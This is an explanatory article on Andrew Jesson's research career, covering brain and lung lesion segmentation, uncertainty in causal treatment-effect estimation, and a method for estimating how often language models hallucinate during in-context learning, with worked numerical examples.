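# Andrew Jesson: career and research from medical imaging to language models

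## Uncertainty in machine learning, and Jesson's work on medical images to 2019

Andrew Jesson is a machine learning researcher who has worked on medical images, the effects of treatments, and language models. He started in Montreal, at McGill University and the medical imaging company Imagia, earned a doctorate at Oxford, and went on to Columbia University and the start-up TensorZero. Much of his work is about how to tell when to trust a model's prediction.

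Most of the dates below come from two short biographies, both titled *Andrew Jesson*. One is a page kept by his Oxford research group, the Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML). The other is an entry in The Org, a directory of company staff.

| Dates | Place | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Master's degree in 2018 | McGill University, Montreal | Undergraduate and master's student; member of Tal Arbel's Probabilistic Vision Group |
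| May 2016 to September 2019 | Imagia, Montreal | Program manager and researcher |
| From 2019 | University of Oxford | Doctoral student of Yarin Gal in OATML |
| 2022 | Meta | Research intern |
| June 2023 to August 2025 | Columbia University | Postdoctoral researcher with David Blei and John Cunningham |
| From July 2025 | TensorZero | Technical staff; the company wound down its project in June 2026 |

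Sources give different dates for the end of Jesson's doctorate. The Org lists it as completed in March 2023, OATML lists him as a doctoral student until 2024, and Oxford's archive records that his thesis was deposited in September 2024. These may be different steps in the same process, since he was at Columbia by the summer of 2023.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone tosses an unfamiliar coin twice and gets one head and one tail, then tosses a second coin a thousand times and gets 500 heads. The best guess for both coins is a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but the guess for the second coin rests on far more evidence.

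Bayesian statistics makes the difference precise. We can start by treating every possible bias of the coin, from "never heads" to "always heads", as equally plausible. Each toss then makes some biases more plausible and others less. To predict the next toss, we average the chance of heads over all the biases, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Averaging over possible explanations in this way gives a Bayesian model's posterior predictive distribution, which is its probabilities for the next observation. For a coin with h heads in n tosses, the average chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). That is 2/4 for the first coin and 501/1002 for the second, or one half in both cases.

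The range of plausible biases, however, narrows with more tosses. After two tosses, the central 95% of the probability covers biases from about 9% to 91% heads. After a thousand, it covers only 47% to 53%.

Statisticians call the uncertainty about the coin's bias epistemic. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The uncertainty from the toss itself is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it, though measuring the speed and spin of each throw might help. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is 0.25 for either coin, which is the sum of an epistemic part and an aleatoric part. For the first coin, the epistemic part is 0.05 and the aleatoric part is 0.20. For the second, the epistemic part is only about 0.00025, so nearly all the variance is aleatoric.

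Both kinds of uncertainty occur in medical images. A scan from an unfamiliar machine, or of a rare disease, may be unlike anything in the training data, and collecting more such scans would help. But if a tumour's edge is blurred in a scan, training the model on more scans won't make that edge any clearer.

### Finding lesions in the brain

Jesson's early work was on segmentation, which means labelling every pixel or voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of an image, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. Diseased tissue often fills only a tiny part of a scan, which makes training difficult. If 99% of voxels are healthy, a model that labels the whole scan healthy is 99% accurate but detects no disease.

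Researchers therefore usually use the Dice score, which ignores correctly labelled background. It is twice the number of voxels that two segmentations share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If an expert and a model each mark 100 voxels and have 80 in common, the score is 0.8. However, *Evaluating White Matter Lesion Segmentations with Refined Sørensen-Dice Analysis* points out that an algorithm can miss small lesions with little effect on its score, even though small new lesions can be a sign that the disease is progressing.

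At McGill, Jesson and Arbel entered a 2015 challenge on multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves lesions in the brain's white matter. The organisers, Carass and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, describe the pair's method, "PVG One", in some detail. It had two levels:

- The first level labelled individual voxels. It used a Markov random field, a statistical model in which a voxel's label depends on its neighbours as well as on its own brightness. Maps built from previously labelled brains supplied the prior probability of finding each of nine healthy tissues at a given location.
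- The second level grouped suspected lesion voxels into candidate lesions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then judged each candidate by its size, its shape and its distance from the healthy tissues.

PVG One had the highest average Dice score of the 14 algorithms when compared with a consensus segmentation of 61 test images. The difference between its score and that of the less experienced of two human raters was small enough to be due to chance. Carass and colleagues computed the consensus from the two raters' markings and the outputs of all 14 algorithms, including PVG One, so it was not an independent standard. The ranking also depended on the measure used. The official winner, a team from IIT Madras, scored lower on Dice than eight other algorithms.

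The human markings were uncertain too. The two raters followed the same written protocol on 82 images, but their markings had a Dice score of only 0.634 when compared with each other. A model trained on such labels inherits the raters' disagreement about where a lesion ends, and marking more scans in the same way would not resolve it.

### The 2017 brain tumour network

One competing method to PVG One in 2015 was a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through layers of learned filters. It had similar Dice scores and ran about ten times faster. By 2017 Jesson and Arbel had moved to neural networks. That year they entered BraTS, an annual brain tumour segmentation challenge. The Perelman School of Medicine lists the 2017 challenge for 14 September in Quebec City, at the medical imaging conference MICCAI.

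Their entry was a 3D fully convolutional network. It consists entirely of filters, so it can take a scan of any size and return a label for each voxel. Such a network needs a wide view to identify parts of the brain and fine detail to draw their boundaries, but the layers with the wide view work at low resolution.

Jesson and Arbel had the network make a prediction at every resolution. It first produced a rough segmentation on a coarse grid, then combined that with finer image features to produce a sharper one. They applied the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, to the predictions at each scale, so the coarse map had to be a reasonable segmentation itself. The finer layers could then use the likely labels nearby as context, along with the image. To deal with the shortage of tumour voxels, Jesson and Arbel also used a curriculum that changed the weights of the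 training samples during training.

In the testing phase, the network achieved Dice scores of 0.860 for the whole tumour, 0.783 for the tumour core and 0.710 for the enhancing tumour, the part that appears brighter on scans after an injection of contrast agent. These results were competitive, though not the best of the year. Stawiaski (2017), in *A Multiscale Patch Based Convolutional Network for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, also trained a network with supervision at several scales and reported scores of 0.900, 0.782 and 0.755 for the same regions. The comparison is rough because BraTS had separate validation and test sets, and Stawiaski does not specify in the abstract which set produced these scores.

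### CASED: changing what the model sees during training

Jesson's best-known result from this period comes from *CASED* (Jesson, Guizard and colleagues, 2018), which addresses the detection of lung nodules, small growths in the lung that can be an early sign of cancer. Jesson was the first of six authors, all of whom worked at Imagia. They presented the work at MICCAI in 2017 and released a preprint the following year.

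Nodules are an extreme case of imbalance. In the public collection of chest CT scans that the team used, they take up less than 1% of the voxels. Detection systems of the time usually coped by working in two stages. A first model flagged anything that might be a nodule, and a second, trained separately, threw out the false alarms. Jesson and colleagues argued that a good enough segmentation would make the second model unnecessary, and that the obstacle was the choice of training examples. CASED stands for Curriculum Adaptive Sampling for Extreme Data Imbalance, and it works as follows:

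1. The scans are cut into small cubes, or patches, 68 voxels on a side (8.5 cm at the resolution used). For each patch the model labels a smaller cube, 8 voxels on a side. A patch counts as a nodule patch if that smaller cube contains at least one nodule voxel.
2. At the start, every training patch is a nodule patch. The model learns to tell a nodule from its immediate surroundings.
3. After each batch of 16 patches, the probability of drawing a nodule patch falls a little and background patches take up more of the training.
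4. The background patches are not a random selection at first. A copy of the current model runs alongside the training and looks for patches where it wrongly reports a nodule, and the sampler favours those. Most lung tissue is easy to recognise, so random background would teach the model very little.
5. Both preferences fade with time. In the limit, every patch in the data is equally likely to appear.

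Each stage guards against a particular failure. A model trained only on nodule patches would be very sensitive but would raise false alarms all over the lung, because it would not have learned what the rest of a scan looks like. The team found that a model trained with the curriculum but without the search for mistakes generally settled into systematic false positives. The last step matters because the model must eventually process whole scans, in which nodules are rare.

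The model was a 3D U-Net, a standard segmentation network that combines coarse and fine features. To turn its output into detections, the team applied a threshold to the probability map, grouped the connected voxels, and reported the centre of each group with its average probability as a confidence score. Processing a whole scan took a few seconds.

The scans came from the LIDC collection, which holds 1,018 CT scans of 1,010 patients, each marked by four radiologists. Where several radiologists had outlined the same nodule, the team kept only the voxels that all of them had included. This gives a clean training target but discards information about where the radiologists disagreed.

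Jesson and colleagues evaluated CASED using the ten-part cross-validation of LUNA16, a public nodule detection benchmark. The score is sensitivity, the share of real nodules found, averaged over seven permitted false alarm rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan. CASED averaged 88.35%, the top score on the leaderboard at the time. The team also trained a version called CASED-Sphere on much poorer annotations, replacing the radiologists' outlines with a ball drawn from each nodule's position and radius.

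| Method | Sensitivity at 1/8 false alarm per scan | At 1 per scan | At 8 per scan | Average over all seven rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASED | 0.759 | 0.903 | 0.959 | 0.883 |
| Aidence | 0.739 | 0.879 | 0.963 | 0.864 |
| CASED-Sphere | 0.701 | 0.862 | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| ZNET | 0.661 | 0.831 | 0.915 | 0.811 |

The result with spheres is arguably more useful in practice, because a point and a radius take far less effort to record than a three-dimensional outline. Using these simpler labels lowered performance by about four percentage points on average and nearly six at the strictest false-alarm rate, but CASED-Sphere still beat ZNET, the best method with a published description.

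The system beat other systems, but the comparison does not show how much of that success was due to its sampling curriculum. The team did not report scores for the same U-Net trained with ordinary sampling, and they combined several models to make the results more reliable.

These numbers are now dated, but the method is still discussed. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, include CASED under curriculum learning and say it handles both imbalance and poor annotation well. However, *Progressive Growing of Patch Size* (2025) notes that CASED depends on large batches of small patches, while modern frameworks such as nnU-Net tend to use large patches and typically process two at a time. It suggests that CASED could be combined with the paper's own curriculum, in which the patches grow during training.

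### A first link to Gal's work

Neither the tumour network nor CASED was designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. CASED produces a probability for each voxel, but as with the two coins, a probability of 50% could have different causes. The voxel could be part of an ambiguous shadow, or it could show a kind of tissue that was rare in the training data.

*Adversarially Learned Mixture Model* (Jesson, Soudan and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Imagia, presents a method for sorting images into categories with few or no labels. This is a common need in medicine, where expert labels are expensive. The method builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It adds a network that takes an image and infers its category and a list of numbers describing its other features. Those numbers depend on the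 category, so similar categories can have similar numbers.

The model accounts for uncertainty when it assigns a category. For each image x, the network produces an average score μ(x) for every category and a spread σ(x). It then draws random noise ε, computes μ(x) + σ(x)ε, and converts the result into probabilities. An image with a large spread can be assigned to different categories on different draws. Jesson and colleagues took this step from a 2017 paper on uncertainty in computer vision by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal, who later became Jesson's supervisor. In that paper, the learned spread represents aleatoric uncertainty.

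The model did well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 2.86% without any labels, compared with 4.10% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labelled examples, its best error rate was 6.43%, worse than two rivals at about 5.7%. These error rates measure only accuracy. The team did not test whether the spread was larger on images the model got wrong, which a user would need to know before relying on the spread as a warning. Jesson left Imagia in September 2019 and joined Gal's group at Oxford, where that kind of test became central to his research.

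## Oxford from 2019: how far to trust an estimated treatment effect

At Oxford, Jesson moved from medical images to the effects of treatments. OATML describes his focus there as personalised decision-making when estimates of cause and effect are uncertain. A typical question is whether a drug would help a particular patient, given only hospital records of who took it and how they fared.

### Effects that nobody can observe directly

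Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what happens if they get the treatment, and Y(0), what happens if they don't. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Researchers therefore estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average difference for people with the same recorded characteristics x:

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E stands for an average, and X might include age, blood pressure and medical history. Suppose 60% of patients of one type who took a drug recovered, and 40% of those who did not take it did. The obvious estimate of the CATE is the difference, 0.20, but it relies on two assumptions.

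One assumption is overlap, which means that people of every recorded type had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. If doctors never give the drug to patients over 80, researchers cannot learn from the records what it would do for them. The other assumption is no hidden confounding, which means that no unrecorded factor affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. If doctors prefer to give the drug to patients who look strong, but don't record that, the drug will seem better than it is.

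A randomised trial solves both problems, but trials can be expensive or unethical. With ordinary records, both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once. Recording more about each patient usually reduces hidden confounding, but it also divides patients into narrower groups, some of which will contain only people who took the drug or only people who did not.

Jesson's doctoral thesis, *Structural and statistical uncertainty in observational causal machine learning at scale* (2024), distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about such effects. Statistical uncertainty comes from fitting a model to a limited dataset, and it shrinks with more examples. Structural uncertainty comes from imprecise knowledge of what causes what, and reducing it generally takes further assumptions or interaction with the world, such as an experiment. A million more records would determine the two recovery rates almost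 exactly, but if they all left out the same confounder, the estimate of 0.20 would be as biased as before.

### Withholding advice where the data run out

*Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) describes how to identify patients whose treatment effects a model cannot estimate reliably. It assumes no hidden confounding. Jesson and Sören Mindermann, also at Oxford, were joint first authors. They wrote it with Gal and with Uri Shalit of the Technion in Israel.

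An ordinary neural network has a single set of weights, the numbers it learns in training. It gives an answer for every patient, even one unlike anybody in its data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, so it represents many networks that fit the training data. The team approximated this with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. For each patient, the method works as follows:

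1. Switch off random units, which amounts to drawing one set of weights.
2. Predict the outcome with treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x), and subtract to get an estimate of the effect.
3. Repeat this 100 times and compute the variance of the estimates, Var[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)].
4. If the variance is above a threshold, withhold the recommendation and refer the patient to an expert. Otherwise, recommend treatment if the estimated effect is positive.

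This variance is the epistemic uncertainty about the effect. If the data include similar patients both with and without the treatment, the 100 estimates will be close together. If no similar patient got the treatment, the data contain little information about μ₁(x), and the estimates spread out. They also spread out for a patient who resembles nobody in the data.

The usual practice was to estimate each patient's propensity score, the probability of getting the treatment given the recorded characteristics, and drop patients with scores near 0 or 1. The team built a dataset called CEMNIST to show how this can go wrong. Images of handwritten digits stand in for patients. Half are nines, of which one in nine gets the treatment. All the twos get it, so they have no overlap between treated and untreated cases. Each of the other digits gets it half the time. Nines are so common that there are still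 twice as many treated nines as treated images of any other digit except two. The treatment's effect on nines is therefore the easiest to learn, but a propensity rule tends to discard them because their scores are low.

When one of the models withheld half its recommendations, its error rate was 1.0% with random withholding, 0.5% with the propensity rule and 0.0% with the uncertainty rule.

The team also used two standard benchmarks that combine real people's characteristics with simulated outcomes. IHDP has 747 children from a trial of home visits by specialists, and ACIC 2016 has 4,802 records from a study of pregnant women and their children. In a harder version of IHDP, the team removed all children of unmarried mothers from the training data but kept them in the test data. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated effect for a model made of two separate networks.

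| Dataset | Share withheld | Random | Propensity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP, unmarried mothers missing from training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The uncertainty rule had the lowest error with all six types of model that the team tried, but the choice of model also mattered. With the same rule, BART, an older method that adds up many decision trees, had an error of 0.9 on ACIC 2016, lower than any of the neural networks. All the evidence comes from simulated outcomes, because real records never contain both of the outcomes needed to check an estimate.

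### Putting a limit on hidden confounding

All 100 estimates can be close together and still be wrong if a hidden confounder has biased the data. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate. The range depends on how much hidden confounding the analyst allows for.

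To express that allowance, they used the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let e(x) be the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics, and e(x, u) the probability if we also knew the hidden factor u. The model assumes that the odds of treatment in the two cases differ by at most a factor of Λ:

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

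If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. (The 2021 paper uses the letter Γ for this limit.)

In the earlier example, the drug had recovery rates of 60% and 40%. If half of these patients took it, the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1. With Λ = 2, a patient's true odds could be anywhere between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, which is a probability of one third to two thirds. Statisticians correct for unequal chances of treatment by weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they got. Someone who had a one-in-three chance of taking the drug, and took it, counts as three people. The weights can therefore range from 1.5 to 3.

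To find the highest possible recovery rate with the drug, we give the largest weight to the patients who recovered and the smallest to those who did not:

(0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5) = 0.75

Reversing the weights gives the lowest rate, 0.43. The same calculation for patients who did not take the drug gives a range from 0.25 to 0.57. With a hidden factor of this strength, the effect could therefore be as low as 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14, which would mean the drug does harm, or as high as 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

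Nathan Kallus and colleagues had proposed this interval in 2019, but their estimation method scaled poorly to large datasets or many characteristics. Jesson and his co-authors trained a neural network to predict the whole distribution of outcomes for a patient, then searched samples from that distribution for the most extreme weighted averages. They also trained several networks and extended the interval at each end by two standard deviations of the networks' bounds. The interval therefore widens for unfamiliar patients and where overlap fails, as well as for larger values of Λ. Later papers call the method Quince.

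To test it, the team hid one characteristic in the IHDP data from the models. Using the full interval to decide when to withhold a recommendation led to fewer errors than using either model uncertainty or the allowance for hidden confounding alone.

### Tight bounds and sharp bounds

The interval from −0.14 to 0.50 is wider than it needs to be. If 50 of 100 patients took the drug, their weights should add up to 100, because together they represent all 100 patients. In the calculation that gave 0.75, however, the 30 who recovered each had a weight of 3 and the 20 who did not each had a weight of 1.5, for a total of 120. If the 20 keep their weight of 1.5, they represent 30 patients. Those who recovered can then represent only the other 70, so the highest possible recovery rate is 0.70. Applying the same rule throughout gives recovery rates of 0.45 to 0.70 with the drug and 0.30 to 0.55 without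 it, so the effect is between −0.10 and 0.40.

Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues set out to estimate these bounds in *B-Learner* (2023). Jesson was the fourth of six authors. They call bounds "valid" if the bounds contain the true effect, and "sharp" if the bounds also exclude every effect that the data and Λ rule out. They describe Jesson's 2021 bounds as valid but generally not sharp, because the method uses only some of the constraints that the sensitivity model implies.

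The team nevertheless claims "tight bounds" in the 2021 abstract. The supporting theorem shows that, with enough data and under certain conditions, the estimates converge to the interval from Kallus and colleagues, but not that this interval is the narrowest possible. After publication, Angela Zhou and Tim Rudner pointed out inaccuracies in the proof, and the team corrected it.

Sharper bounds do not determine the sign of the effect in the drug example, and their practical benefit can be small. When Oprescu and colleagues repeated the IHDP test, the neural network version of the B-Learner and Quince performed almost equally well. The B-Learner has other advantages. It works with many kinds of model, including random forests, and errors in its intermediate estimates affect the final bounds less.

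### Who chooses Λ?

The main objection to all of these intervals is that Λ cannot be estimated from the data. The same records could come from a hospital with no hidden confounding or from one with a great deal, so the analyst has to choose a value for Λ.

Assuming the wrong Λ can lead to a much worse treatment policy. In one of the 2021 simulations, where the true Λ was about 4.5, the team measured the squared gap between the cost of the recommended policy and the cost of the best policy, multiplied by 100. This error was 0.13 when they assumed the correct Λ and 3.99 when they assumed about 1.6. Assuming too much confounding did less damage. When the true value was 1.6 and the team assumed 4.5, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.38.

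Oprescu and colleagues accept that the choice of Λ is up to the analyst, but suggest two ways to inform it. The analyst can leave out a recorded characteristic, see what value of Λ that corresponds to, and ask whether the records could be missing something equally important. Or they can increase Λ until the conclusion changes, then judge whether that much confounding is plausible.

In the drug example, the interval first reaches zero at Λ = 1.5 with either set of bounds. At that value, the hidden factor could move a patient's chance of getting the drug from 50% to 40% or 60%. A doctor who knows how colleagues prescribe may well have a view on whether a shift of that size is realistic.

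The B-Learner paper does the same with real data on 9,915 people in the United States. Earlier studies had often assumed no hidden confounding and found that eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan, strongly increases financial assets. At a Λ of around 1.8, about half the lower bounds were negative. Such a result gives the analyst a more concrete question, but answering it still takes knowledge from outside the data. The comparison with recorded characteristics is reassuring only if the missing factor is no stronger than the recorded ones.

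### Doses, aerosols and clouds

Many treatments are a matter of degree, such as the dose of a drug or the amount of pollution in the air. Jesson, Solal and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions*, extended the sensitivity model to these cases. The probability of any exact dose is zero, so they had to use probability densities. A density can be greater than 1, in which case the term 1 − e in the odds formula would be negative. They therefore limited the ratio of the densities themselves:

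1/Λ ≤ p(t | x) / p(t | y, x) ≤ Λ

Here t is the dose and y is the person's potential outcome at that dose. The result is a curve of average outcomes at different doses, with a band around it that widens as Λ increases. Density ratios are hard to interpret, so the paper also translates Λ into the share of the outcome's unexplained range that hidden confounders would account for. For example, an analyst can compute the band for hidden confounders that account for half of that range.

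Jesson developed the method with climate scientists in Oxford's physics department, including Alyson Douglas, Peter Manshausen and Philip Stier. They study aerosols, tiny particles in the air that come partly from human emissions. Cloud droplets form when water condenses on these particles. More particles tend to make the droplets smaller and the clouds brighter and longer-lasting, so the clouds reflect more sunlight. Hidden confounding is almost certain because the weather affects both aerosols and clouds, and satellites measure only part of it.

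The group had already tried Quince on this problem. In *Using Non-Linear Causal Models to Study Aerosol-Cloud Interactions in the Southeast Pacific* (2021), Jesson, Manshausen and colleagues divided satellite observations into high and low aerosol levels. Quince estimated that high levels shrink cloud droplets on average, and the estimated effect was about one and a half times as large as a linear model's. In dry, unstable air, Quince estimated that high levels enlarge droplets. The true effects were unknown, so the estimates could not be checked against them.

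The 2022 study treated the aerosol level as continuous and estimated its effect on how much light clouds block. It also used a transformer, a type of neural network, to account for conditions in neighbouring places, which made its predictions considerably more accurate. Once the team allowed for hidden confounding, the band was wide enough to fit both the hypothesis that aerosols make clouds much thicker and the hypothesis that they have little effect. The satellite data measured aerosols only indirectly, and the daily averages covered areas one degree of latitude and longitude across, which could mix different types of cloud. The team presented the study as a test of the method and called for more validation of its results by experts.

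### Choosing whose outcome to measure

Sometimes the records show who got a treatment, but finding out how each person fared takes an expensive test such as a biopsy. In *Causal-BALD* (2021), Jesson, Panagiotis Tigas and colleagues asked which patients to test first. Jesson and Tigas, both members of OATML, were joint first authors.

Picking the patients whose treatment effect is most uncertain is a natural approach, but overlap often fails for these patients. If everyone of a certain type took the drug, a biopsy of one more shows how that patient fared with it but not how they would have fared without it, so the effect remains unknown and the test is largely wasted.

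The paper's preferred rule gives each patient this score:

Var[μ(x, t)] × Var[CATE(x)] / Var[μ(x, t′)]

Here t is the treatment the patient got, t′ is the alternative, and each variance measures how much the model's predictions differ between draws of its weights. The score is high when the model's predictions are very uncertain for the outcome a test would reveal and fairly certain for the outcome under t′.

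For example, two patients, Anna and Ben, might each have a measurable outcome with a variance of 1. The variance of the other outcome is 0.1 for Anna and 10 for Ben. If the two predictions vary independently, the variance of the effect is their sum, 1.1 for Anna and 11 for Ben. The natural approach would test Ben first, but the new rule would test Anna first because her score is 1 × 1.1 / 0.1 = 11 and Ben's is 1 × 11 / 10 = 1.1.

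Jesson and colleagues tested the rule on a synthetic dataset, IHDP and another set of digit images. With the same number of labels, it produced more accurate effect estimates than random selection, a propensity rule and an earlier method for choosing patients. It also beat a simpler rule, which considers only uncertainty about the measurable outcome, by a statistically significant margin on two of the three datasets.

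The savings may be smaller in practice than these results suggest. On the digit images, the method used 3,000 labelled examples for training, but the team used another 15,000 to choose between versions of the model. They acknowledge that such a validation set may not be available. The method also assumes no hidden confounding. If that assumption is wrong, the method could select patients in a way that makes the estimates worse for some groups, and the model's uncertainty would not reveal the problem.

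Jesson also co-authored two papers on choosing gene experiments for drug discovery. *GeneDisco* (Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues, 2021), on which he was third of seven authors, compared nine ways of choosing which genes to disable next, using data from four laboratory screens. He was fourth of seven on DiscoBAX (2023), a method led by Clare Lyle. It looks for a small set of gene interventions with large effects through different mechanisms, since a result in laboratory cells may not carry over to patients. *Practical Bayesian Algorithm Execution via Posterior Sampling* (2024) later used the DiscoBAX problem as a test case, with 5,000 genes.

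## Columbia from 2023: estimating how often a language model hallucinates

In June 2023 Jesson moved to Columbia University, where his work on uncertainty shifted from treatment effects to language models. He was a postdoc with David Blei, a professor of statistics and computer science, and John Cunningham, a statistician whose work includes using machine learning to study biological intelligence. Jesson worked on one paper about circuits, small parts of a network said to carry out a particular task, but mainly on two papers about when to trust a model that learns from examples in its prompt.

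*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024) presents a way to estimate how often a generative model will hallucinate. Jesson shared first authorship with Nicolas Beltran-Velez, from Columbia's computer science department. Their co-authors were Quentin Chu, Sweta Karlekar, Cunningham and Blei at Columbia, and Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal at Oxford.

### Learning from a prompt

In-context learning means using examples in a model's prompt to do a task, without changing the model's weights. In the paper's opening example, the prompt contains four news items labeled Sports, Science, World and Business, and an unlabeled fifth item about a defeat for British canoeists. The team had Llama-2-7b, a small model that Meta released in 2023, generate 24 labels for the fifth item. Eighteen were "Sports", the correct label. The other six were "Olympics" three times, and "Athletics", "Entertainment"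 and "Other" once each.

Most of these mistakes are understandable, because four examples aren't enough to show whether the labels are broad newspaper sections or something more specific. More examples would make that clearer, so much of the uncertainty is epistemic, in the terms of Jesson's earlier work.

The paper makes this precise by assuming that a hidden rule f generated the examples, much as a coin's unknown bias generates its tosses. Averaging over the rules still plausible given the examples D gives the posterior predictive distribution for the answer to a new question x:

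p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, f) p(f | D) df

Jesson and his co-authors acknowledge that they are assuming a language model's probabilities for its next answer y approximate this average. Llama 2 was not explicitly trained to do this.

### What counts as a hallucination

If we knew the rule, we could collect the answers that it makes likely. The paper defines a likely set A(f, x) as any set that contains the answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

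P(Y ∈ A(f, x) | f, x) ≥ 1 − ε

A hallucination is an answer outside this set. The true hallucination rate (THR) is the probability that the model, given the examples, produces such an answer when the true rule is f*:

THR(f*, x) = P(Y ∉ A(f*, x)), with Y drawn from p(y | x, D)

The true rule is unknown in practice, so the posterior hallucination rate (PHR) averages over the rules still plausible given the prompt:

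PHR(x) = E[THR(f, x) | D]

Suppose the four news items leave only two possible rules. The first has a 75% probability and labels the canoeing story "Sports", and the second has a 25% probability and labels it "Olympics". A Bayesian model would answer "Sports" 75% of the time. Its THR is 25% if the first rule is true and 75% if the second is, so the PHR is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. If more examples raised the probability of the first rule to 95%, the PHR would fall to 0.095.

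This sense of "hallucination" is narrower than the usual one, a confident falsehood. The PHR does not measure whether answers are factually true. "Olympics" is a fair description of a canoeing story, but it counts as a hallucination if the rule calls for "Sports". If all the examples in a prompt repeated the same factual error, an answer that repeated it could count as correct.

### How the algorithm works

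A language model gives probabilities for text but not for rules, so the PHR cannot be computed directly. The algorithm uses a long list of examples as a substitute for a rule:

1. Start with the examples in the prompt. Have the model generate another question and answer, add the pair to the prompt, and repeat until the list is long enough.
2. Sample answers to the user's question from this extended prompt, and record the log probability of each. The value that cuts off the lowest share ε of them is the threshold.
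3. Sample answers to the same question from the original prompt. Count the share whose log probability under the extended prompt is below the threshold.
4. Repeat the whole process with newly generated examples each time, and average the shares.

If the original examples make the task clear, the generated ones will follow the same rule in every run, and few answers will fall below the threshold. Different runs will follow different rules if the task is ambiguous, so many answers that were likely under the original prompt will be improbable under an extended one.

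The justification is a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob, which implies that a long enough list of examples from a rule contains as much information as the rule itself. For the coin that came up heads once in two tosses, we can generate the next toss from the current chance of heads, add it to the record, update the chance, and repeat. After thousands of generated tosses, the share of heads settles at a value that differs from run to run. About 95% of runs end between 9% and 91%, the same range of biases that the two real tosses left plausible. Generating a long continuation is therefore equivalent to drawing a rule at random from those still plausible.

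The algorithm needs the log probabilities of answers, so it cannot be used with a service that returns only text. It also takes a lot of computation. With the team's settings for language models, a single question requires 50 generated examples and 1,000 sampled answers.

### A test with known rules

To compare the PHR with the true hallucination rate, the team needed tasks whose rules they knew. They adapted the Llama 2 design to sequences of numbers and trained a model from scratch on points from 8,000 random curves, with a little noise added. They then tested it on 200 new curves. With ε set to 0.05, they counted a prediction as a hallucination if it fell outside the central 95% range around the true curve.

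The PHR followed the true rate closely when the prompt had few examples, which is when errors are most common. Both rates fell as examples were added, but the PHR increasingly underestimated the true rate.

Jesson and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. The trained model may only roughly approximate the Bayesian average, and the PHR differs from the THR because it averages over many possible curves. The second reason can explain a mismatch on a single curve, but it less easily explains a consistent gap, because the PHR is defined as the expected THR. If the model's predictions are exact, the two should agree on average over many random curves.

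The team also tried straight lines and cubic curves, for which they could calculate the PHR almost exactly. The algorithm's estimates were close to those values, which the team took as support for the second reason. However, they show this comparison only for prompts with one, two or eight examples, and the underestimate was worst with long prompts.

### Tests on Llama 2 and Gemma 2

The language experiments used six public datasets and prompts with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples. For each prompt length, the team drew 50 sets of examples and tested 10 questions with each set. They extended each prompt by only five generated examples. The true rules were unknown, so they compared the PHR with the model's error rate.

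| Dataset | Task | PHR follows error rate, Llama-2-7b | PHR follows error rate, Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | Yes | Yes |
| Subjectivity | Is a sentence about a film subjective or objective? | Yes | Yes |
| AG News | Which of four topics is a news item about? | Yes | Yes |
| Medical QP | Do two medical questions mean the same? | No | Yes |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | No | Yes |
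| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | No | No |

Llama-2-7b did little better than chance on the three datasets where the PHR failed. Its probabilities there were a poor approximation of the right Bayesian average, so the main assumption did not hold. Gemma-2-9b, a Google model, was also close to chance on Medical QP, but the PHR still followed its error rate, which the team found surprising.

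These results depend on the choice of ε. Suppose a rule labels a story "Business" 10% of the time and "Sports" 90% of the time. With ε at 0.05, the likely set includes "Business" as a normal result of the rule, while with ε at 0.75 it includes only "Sports". The team used 0.75 for the comparison with error rates because each question in these datasets has one correct label. They found that the PHR predicted errors well only when ε was above 0.5. A low ε suits tasks with many acceptable answers.

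With ε at 0.05, they compared the PHR with another measure, the model hallucination rate. For this measure, they again counted the answers that became improbable, but used real examples from the same dataset instead of generated ones. The PHR tracked the model hallucination rate on all six datasets, including those where Llama-2-7b performed near chance. That suggests the generated examples are a reasonable substitute for real ones, but it is weak evidence about accuracy, because both measures use probabilities from the same model.

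On SST2, the PHR accounted for 70% of the variation in Llama-2-7b's error rate. Doubling both the number of extended prompts and the number of sampled answers raised this to 76%. For the larger Llama-2-13b, with the original amount of sampling, the figure was 67%.

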